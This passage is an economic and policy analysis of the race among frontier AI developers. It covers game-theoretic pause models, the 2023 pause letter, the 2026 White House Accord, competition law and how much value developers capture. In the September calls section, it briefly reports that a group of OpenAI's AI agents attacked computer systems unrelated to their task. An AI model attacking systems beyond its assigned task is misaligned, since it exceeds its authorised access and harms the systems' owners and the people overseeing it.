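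A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each over nine rounds, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect about 5, so always choosing Unsafe against that rival was slightly better.

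Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference, and people often chose Unsafe even at 90 percent. They had also expected people who disliked risk in a separate task to choose Safe more often, but found no significant link.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. When two players were level, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

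The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. If both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis excluded players' first choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and caution that they do not establish causation.

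Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. It also left out the shared catastrophe central to the theoretical models, because a player who chose Unsafe risked a setback only for themselves. The results are most useful as evidence that people respond to a rival's last move, which models where each player makes a single fixed choice cannot capture.

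### Would fewer developers be safer?

If competition makes developers hurry, one remedy is to have fewer of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Gan's formula gives the following results for different numbers of labs, with the value of the prize unchanged:

| Number of labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
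|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

A single lab has no one to race and bears all the danger that its speed adds to the industry, so it behaves as it would under the common rule. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last rival. A merger from three labs to two would still leave the chance of catastrophe above 50%. In Polborn's earlier model, such a merger could even make the remaining two labs more reckless.

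A monopolist would still ignore harm to outsiders. Gan's single lab is cautious only because a catastrophe would destroy its own future profits. It would be less cautious if its owners expected to lose little from one, or if they valued a small chance of enormous wealth more than other people did.

Customers would also pay more under a monopoly. Suppose demand for AI services is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 20. Three firms that each choose how much to sell, given what the others sell, will supply 60 units at a price of 40, while a monopolist will supply 40 units at a price of 60. The monopolist's profit is 1,600, compared with 1,200 for the three firms together, but customers' gains fall from 1,800 to 800, so society loses 600 in each period. That loss would be small compared with the benefit of avoiding a likely catastrophe, but large if the danger turned out to be slight.

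Concentration creates risks of its own. Choi and colleagues point out that if banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on a few models, one flaw could disrupt all of them at once. They also describe how a leading lab can use its best models to develop better ones, and so move further ahead. Restoring competition might then be impossible, even if the danger that justified the monopoly had passed.

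The winner's power is harder to include in these calculations. In Gan's model, the total is the same whichever lab wins the prize, which is reasonable if the prize is only money. But Tan assumes that the first developer of AGI would dominate its rivals militarily and politically as well as economically. If that is right, it matters a great deal who wins, and a merger would decide in advance that the winner would be whoever controlled the merged company.

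Such a merger would also not stop a race with developers in other countries, who might hurry more if they feared what a single foreign company, or the government that controlled it, could do with its lead.

A common rule or a public project can reduce the danger without creating a monopoly. In Gan's model, three labs under a common rule are exactly as cautious as one lab alone, so the benefit comes from limiting their speed together rather than from combining their ownership. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can help, even though it adds another developer. However, the government running it would gain some of the same power and would need to be willing to go slowly when its rivals did not.

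## 2018–2026: Attempts by AI developers to slow down together

A common rule slows a race because no developer can gain by going faster than the others. Between 2018 and 2026, AI developers made promises, signed letters and joined an accord at the White House, but few of these steps changed how much a company could gain by going faster.

### Early promises and the 2023 pause letter

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter that warned against a race in the last stages of developing AGI. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

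If OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was closer to AGI and help it instead, both would avoid the most dangerous part of the race. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The promise might even have encouraged other developers to hurry, since the first to come within two years of AGI would gain OpenAI's help. It also didn't reduce OpenAI's own reward for finishing first, as a limit on investors' profits could have done.

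A year later, three OpenAI researchers set out what would make such cooperation likelier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions: companies trust each other, gain a lot if all of them are careful, lose little if they are careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and lose a lot if everyone rushes. The following payoffs to one company show how the conditions work together:

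| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company is careful | 60 | −40 |
| Company rushes | 50 | 0 |

The company should be careful only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be. If it would lose 10 instead of 40 by being careful alone, that threshold would fall to 50 percent. But if rushing past a careful rival earned 70 instead of 50, the company would rush even if it were certain that the rival would be careful.

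Askell and colleagues suggested correcting misconceptions about AI development, sharing safety research, allowing more outside oversight and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. They assumed that going first is an advantage, but acknowledged that it may not be, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also assumed for simplicity that companies care only about profit, but warned that treating companies as if this were true could make it true.

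In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading labs did not pause. One of the signatories, Elon Musk, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

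Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried researchers. He wrote that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Labs would also have been tempted to break a voluntary pause. If the three labs in Gan's model promised to keep to the common rule's pace, a lab that secretly finished a month early would gain about 2.75 percent of its expected wealth and lose less than 0.1 percent from its share of the added danger.

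### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing development of stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited this decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

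In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three labs cut its research share from 50 to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 68 percent. If all three did so, it would fall to 52 percent. On these figures, dropping the pledge made sense for Anthropic, but the pledge still had some value for everyone else.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a single company can also influence its rivals through a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. The race gives companies a reason to be safer but does not make speed less profitable.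 Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### When one firm can stop and expect the other to follow

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would make such a pause possible.

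In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while at least one of them is still advancing. Once one firm has stopped, the other should stop too if the yearly risk of disaster is higher than the percentage by which another year of progress would raise its profit.

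Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, the risk of disaster is 21 percent a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent, all compounded continuously. Each firm would then stop if it knew that the other had stopped. Its choices have the following values, as multiples of its current yearly profit:

| Outcome for one firm | Value |
|---|---:|
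| Both stop immediately | 10.0 |
| It stops, and the rival notices after 1 year on average and stops | 8.1 |
| Both continue forever | 6.3 |
| It stops, and the rival notices after 5 years on average and stops | 5.4 |
| It stops, and the rival never does | 2.8 |

If each firm immediately sees what the other does, either can stop and count on the other to follow. If firms see each other's actions after an average delay of one year, stopping first is still better than racing forever. Once the average delay exceeds three years, stopping first is worse, because the firm that stops loses business and remains exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. Both firms may then race until a disaster happens, although both would prefer to stop.

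Quick detection cannot help if the firms think the risk is small. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, each firm in the example would continue even if its rival had stopped. Companies that disagree about the danger may therefore fail to agree on a pause even when they can observe each other perfectly.

### Why better monitoring can make stopping harder

A firm may also worry that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose each firm is 93 percent sure that the other is rational and will stop immediately, and gives a 7 percent chance to a rival that never stops. Each firm can stop immediately as well, or continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped:

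| Value to one firm | Proof takes 5 years on average | Proof takes 1 year on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop immediately | 9.49 | 9.49 |
| Wait for proof | 9.44 | 9.65 |

When monitoring is slow, a firm that waits for proof risks disaster for too long, so it does better by stopping. Faster monitoring makes waiting less risky, and the firm no longer wants to stop first. But if both firms wait for proof, neither will stop. Fudenberg and Koh found that even faster monitoring can make an early stop stable again, because a firm can then stop and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

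They also found that the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### Pausing while safety catches up

Companies can usually resume work after a pause, so *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, there is no risk as long as neither firm's technology is ahead of safety research. If one gets ahead, the risk continues, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

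If both firms start level with safety research, keeping pace with it is worth more to them than racing when:

**Hazard from racing > (1 − g)(α − β)**

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If α is 30 percent a year, β is 10 percent and safety research moves at half of top speed, both firms gain from slowing to that speed when the hazard is above 10 percent a year. If safety research moves at three-quarters of top speed, the threshold falls to 5 percent, because the firms give up less by slowing to match it.

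The firms may race even if they would gain from slowing down together. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would rather pause than add to the danger. In between, each firm paces itself if it expects the other to do so and races if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but racing can remain stable even if that research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

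Secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can see only a rival's released models, the rival can build a large lead before they respond. A longer delay between developing a model and releasing it therefore makes cheating more attractive.

### The employees' letter and the September calls

Where both racing and pacing are stable, a public statement could help by changing what companies expect of each other, even if it changes no one's profits. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter said that every company was under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said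 he signed partly because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

The signatories did not commit their companies to slowing down. Their request was still practical, because a company cannot rely on its rivals to slow down unless it can check their pace.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon supported him. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

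His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

The evaluators could help a company learn sooner that its rivals have slowed down or broken a promise. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. But the company would need to hear what they had found at its rivals, and the evaluators' reports would have to cover models still in development.

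Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

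### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls:

| Layer | What each company should do |
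|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix any problems |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive reports from the teams and auditors |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, though its text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

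In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race in place, because each lab still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before by arriving early. The audits could still lower the risk by making safety research more productive, but labs would respond by racing faster:

| Safety research becomes | Risk if labs kept their speed | Research share they would choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
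| No more productive | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% more productive | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% more productive | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as productive | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Audits would be worthwhile in this model, but a lot of danger would remain. Making audits compulsory would not change this as long as labs could still choose their speed.

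The labs in Gan's model keep to one speed, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, audits could help firms slow down together if the audits revealed what each firm was doing. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals may learn little from the audits.

### A speed limit in law

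In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to control the pace of the most advanced work. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

Of these attempts, the speed limit would most directly reduce what a lab gains by working faster. Suppose each generation of models takes four months to build, and a lab could cut this to three by moving computing power from customers to research. Over two years, it would complete eight generations instead of six. If every lab also had to wait three months after each generation, it would complete 4 instead of 3.4, so working faster would gain it less than a third as much.

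A company might avoid the ninety-day wait by improving its models in many small steps, so the law would need to count their combined effect. The wait may also be too short to find and fix a serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, evaluators will need the power to extend the wait.

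### Competition law

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. American law forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A court might see a joint limit on AI research as an agreement to limit output.

Regulators have previously acted against agreements to slow a technology. In 1969, the United States Department of Justice accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies would be slowing a technology that might cause harm, whereas the carmakers held back one that would have reduced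 it.

An agreement between AI developers to slow down may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

Companies have more freedom to do research together or set technical standards. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, American courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying projects instead of condemning them automatically. The White House Accord says its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise concerns. Gan suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be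 harmless.

Companies that meet to discuss their research plans could also learn enough to avoid competing for customers. Even an honest agreement could slow development more than is good for society, because the companies would not count everything customers lose by waiting. A law reduces both risks, because companies do not have to negotiate with one another and legislators can weigh what customers lose. American competition law also generally allows rivals to lobby together for a law, even when a private agreement with the same effect would be illegal.

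Some officials value competition between AI labs. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it "a blessing" that labs overtook one another every week. He was urging regulators to leave the market alone because it was competitive, and that reasoning would do little to justify letting the labs stop competing.

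### Rivals in other countries

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei thinks a general pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would instead slow down enough to use part of the American lead for safety, keep restricting chip exports, and seek an agreement with China. He also welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents.

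If American companies are nine months ahead, they can pause for nine months before a rival catches up. A longer pause makes the world safer only if the rival also slows down. Using the whole lead would leave the Americans less time to respond if the rival then refused to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. An agreement would then depend on how quickly each country could detect cheating and whether it believed the other would ever stop. Detecting cheating and believing the other side would stop are probably both harder for governments than for companies in one country. Some researchers have therefore proposed that each country could deter cheating by threatening to sabotage the other's data centres, but a mistaken accusation could start a conflict.

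### Whether leading companies want protection

Critics also suspect that AI companies want rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November proposal "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

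A rule that slows every company equally helps the leader by making it harder to overtake. Amodei would therefore have a commercial reason to support such a rule whether or not he was sincerely worried. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. That would be better evidence of sincerity than his support for a common rule, but outsiders cannot easily check how much the company gave up.

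The charge matters less if the rules do not favour the leaders. Audits with high fixed costs burden small companies most, so a law could exempt companies whose models are far behind the frontier. A waiting period that applied only to the strongest models would let those companies catch up while the leaders waited. The race would then be harder to keep slow, because more companies would be near the frontier.

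## 2022–2026: How much of the value of frontier AI its developers can keep

How much of the value of frontier AI its developers keep affects both whether they invest and how hard they race. Past innovators usually kept little of the value they created, about 2.2 percent by Nordhaus's estimate. Frontier AI developers also share the value of AI with chip makers, data-centre owners, rivals and customers. Yet critics who suspect AI companies of protecting their lead assume that the lead is worth a lot, an assumption also built into models of AI races in which the winner takes a large prize.

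### Where the money goes

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the industry into infrastructure (chips and data centres), models, and the applications that companies build on models. Chip makers have received the largest share of the revenue so far. The table combines the paper's figures for the chip designer Nvidia with figures for the two largest independent model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic figures come from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

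| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | Year to January 2025 | $130 billion | Net profit of $73 billion |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |

The adjusted figures leave out some costs, including pay in shares. Anthropic's official result was a loss of $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing convertible notes after the company's shares rose.

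Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and Anthropic kept about 10 cents. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and paid nearly half of it, $5.6 billion, to its computing suppliers. Nvidia can charge so much partly because few factories can make the most advanced chips, and most of those are in Taiwan. Other chip designers had about a third of the market by the end of 2025, according to data cited by CNAS, so Nvidia's position may weaken.

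Most of the investment goes into data centres. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These companies use some of the computing power themselves and rent out much of the rest. Computing power is much the same whoever sells it, so its owners are protected from competition mostly by the cost of building on that scale. Their profits also depend on how long the chips stay useful, because better ones appear every year or so.

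Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year was only $482 million, because it rents most of its computing power. But it has signed data-centre contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount, so it would still owe about $441 billion if its customers left.

Popular applications can also lose money. OpenAI's video app Sora attracted many users but cost more to run than it earned. A company that sells legal software built on someone else's model, for example, may do better if the software can run on any model and is hard for customers to replace. If customers insist on a particular model, its developer has the stronger position.

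The leading model developer has also changed. OpenAI had a large head start after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was about $6.7 billion, well below Anthropic's. OpenAI's revenue then grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

### What users gain

None of these accounts include the value that users get beyond what they pay. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for American consumers. They asked people in a survey whether they would give up generative AI tools for a month in return for a payment, and varied the amount. The average user wanted about $98. With about 82 million users, this comes to:

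**82 million × $98 × 12 months = about $96 billion a year**

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had about $7 billion in U.S. revenue from generative AI that year, about 7 percent of the two amounts combined. Their profit would have been a smaller share.

People often ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the estimate may be too high. It also measures the value of all AI tools together. Someone who would want $98 to give up all of them might want almost nothing to give up ChatGPT alone, because Claude or Gemini could do most of the same things. This is largely why no single developer can charge $98.

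The estimate leaves out the losses of people harmed by AI, such as illustrators who get fewer commissions. It also leaves out gains to businesses, which now provide most of the revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that saves $1,000 of staff time with $100 of AI gains $900, but competition may soon force it to pass the saving on to its customers.

### What protects a developer

A developer's main protection is secrecy. It can sell a model's answers while keeping the weights and training methods to itself. It can also keep its strongest models for internal use, which prevents rivals from copying their answers. CNAS imagines a lab whose model is good at picking stocks. The lab might earn more by trading on the model's predictions than by selling access to them, much as Hirshleifer's speculators profited from knowing something first.

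Computing power is the next barrier. A newcomer needs chips, electricity and data centres to train a frontier model, and established companies have reserved much of the supply years in advance.

Customers may also stay with a supplier after its model has fallen behind. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which many companies have built into the systems they use to test and release software. To replace it, they would have to change those systems and repeat security checks. PitchBook puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months and expects these switching costs to last longer. But the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to the 11,900 reported in its prospectus. If so many companies could adopt a new supplier that quickly, some could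 probably leave quickly too.

A survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers some evidence that customers pay for more than the model. Developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and Mozilla attributes the gap to the tools around the models rather than to the models' abilities. Closed models usually come with hosting, support and security certificates, while a company that downloads weights has to arrange these itself.

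Finally, a developer can profit from its head start. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month more than it costs to run, until an open-weight model matches it and competition removes the margin. The developer makes $1 billion if its lead lasts four months but loses $1 billion if it lasts two, so a difference of a few weeks can determine whether a frontier model is profitable.

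### How rivals catch up

The price of an AI capability falls quickly once several companies can offer it. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. CNAS reports that users of the newest models still pay roughly what they used to, but for much better models. A developer can therefore hold its price only by replacing its model with a better one. The decline may slow, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026.

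Arrow warned that employees take what they know to other firms. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, then worked at Anthropic and later at Thinking Machines. Labs have offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars, so part of the return on AI research goes to the researchers instead of the shareholders.

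Published research spreads knowledge even faster. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google also had the money and the computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it, as *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out. The paper also describes how DeepSeek, in late 2024, published its methods for a model that outperformed GPT-4. The training run cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million excludes the research that made the run possible, but others did not have to repeat that research once DeepSeek had published its methods.

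A rival can also learn from the product itself through distillation, which means training a competing model on the answers a developer sells. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models against their terms of service, and in April 2026 the White House announced an initiative to counter the practice. CNAS considers it unclear how much the followers depend on distillation. Blocking it would lengthen the leaders' head start if the followers depend on it heavily, but would change little if they mostly rely on their own research.

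The lag between closed and open-weight models indicates how quickly rivals catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score was 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

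Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own index of abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security, and *How far behind are open models?* compares nine tests that have public questions with eight that have secret ones.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---:|
| Raschka's method, best model on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
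| Raschka's method, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new tasks, so a lag of three months may understate how far behind they are. All the figures compare publicly available models. A lab's unreleased models may be further ahead, but they earn nothing from customers until the lab sells access to them or uses them in its products.

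Estimates differ widely on how much cheaper open-weight models are than closed ones. CNAS cites an analysis in which open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than equivalent closed models and have about 30 percent of the market. Mozilla compares the best models of each kind and finds that the open one costs 60 percent as much as the closed one. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, but people who use such a service find it easiest to switch between models.

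Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. An earlier Interconnects review of the field described closed models as making more valuable tasks possible, and open models as cutting the cost of any task they can manage. On this account, developers of closed models can charge high prices mainly for tasks AI has only just become able to do. If every advance became public at once, as in Gan's case of ideal publication, they could not charge high prices even for those. A lag of a few months lets them do so briefly, which is still enough to make racing worthwhile.

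### What developers owe to authors

Developers also depend on work that other people own. They train language models on books, articles and websites, and American courts are still deciding when they need permission to copy this material. The main question is whether training counts as fair use, which copyright law allows without payment.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its models on books, including printed books it had bought and scanned. On this reasoning, an author receives the royalty on one copy, however much the developer later earns from the model. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors in that case had not shown that Meta's models harmed sales of their books. But he thought such copying would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works. Under his approach, authors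 with better evidence could demand payment, and developers would lose part of the return to them.

Alsup's ruling did not excuse Anthropic for downloading and keeping pirated books. The company settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The sum is large for authors but equals about twelve days of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The settlement covers past piracy and does not set a price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys its books legally would owe nothing more for training on them.

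On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from the legal database Westlaw when it used them to train a competing legal search tool. The decision protects an owner whose material helps a rival take its customers. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle how much the developer of a general-purpose model owes. Lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

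Stronger rights for authors could reduce competition among developers as well as their profits. If each developer had to pay $2 billion for licences, the largest companies could afford it but many smaller ones could not, so the survivors might face less competition. Negotiating with millions of owners, any of whom could refuse, could also lead to the deadlock that Heller and Eisenberg feared for gene patents. But if authors earn too little to keep writing, there will be fewer new books for people to read and for future models to train on.

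### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the total cost of producing a given quantity, this means:

**C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)**

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described competition in frontier AI at the time as fierce, but worried that the market could tip towards one or a few companies, especially if these also controlled chips or cloud computing. Their reasons were that training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, and that a general model can do many jobs that would otherwise need separate products.

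Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. Using rough figures for OpenAI, they suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion. Two firms that split the same customers would together spend $7 billion instead of $6 billion, so one firm would still be cheaper by the definition above. But on these figures the market could support several firms, and the waste would be modest.

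The result depends on which costs the calculation includes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, which suggests that a single training run is only a small part of a frontier developer's costs. If each firm needed $5 billion of research, two firms would spend $15 billion to earn $10 billion, and only one could survive. The market has grown a great deal since 2024, but so has the cost of staying at the frontier, and OpenAI's losses still exceed its revenue.

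Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument about firms just behind the frontier. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so it falls by seven-eighths in two years. Each improvement at the frontier also takes far more computing power than the last, so a model slightly worse than the best is relatively cheap to train. They compare a frontier developer to a railway whose rivals could lay the same track for half the price eight months later.

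They also doubt that AI companies benefit from user data in the way social networks benefit from having more members. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems with checkable answers, which does not require many customers. Interconnects leaves this more open, because closed labs could start to train models continuously on user feedback, which would favour companies with more users.

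So far, the evidence fits Goldstein and Salib's account better. Several companies have led since 2022, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. But people did most of the research during this period. If AI takes over the research, a leader could use its better models to improve faster than anyone else, and open-weight models could fall further behind.

### What each kind of market would reward

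CNAS does not predict which market will emerge, but describes several possibilities. They would give developers quite different reasons to invest:

| Market for models | What would pay | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | Getting too far ahead for anyone to catch up | It could afford to be careful and control access, but governments might depend on it too much to regulate it |
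| A few leading developers | Frequent improvement, and reliability where customers can judge it | Customers could switch, but developers might neglect safety to release first |
| Many interchangeable models | Low costs | AI would be cheap and widely available, but harder to keep from dangerous users |
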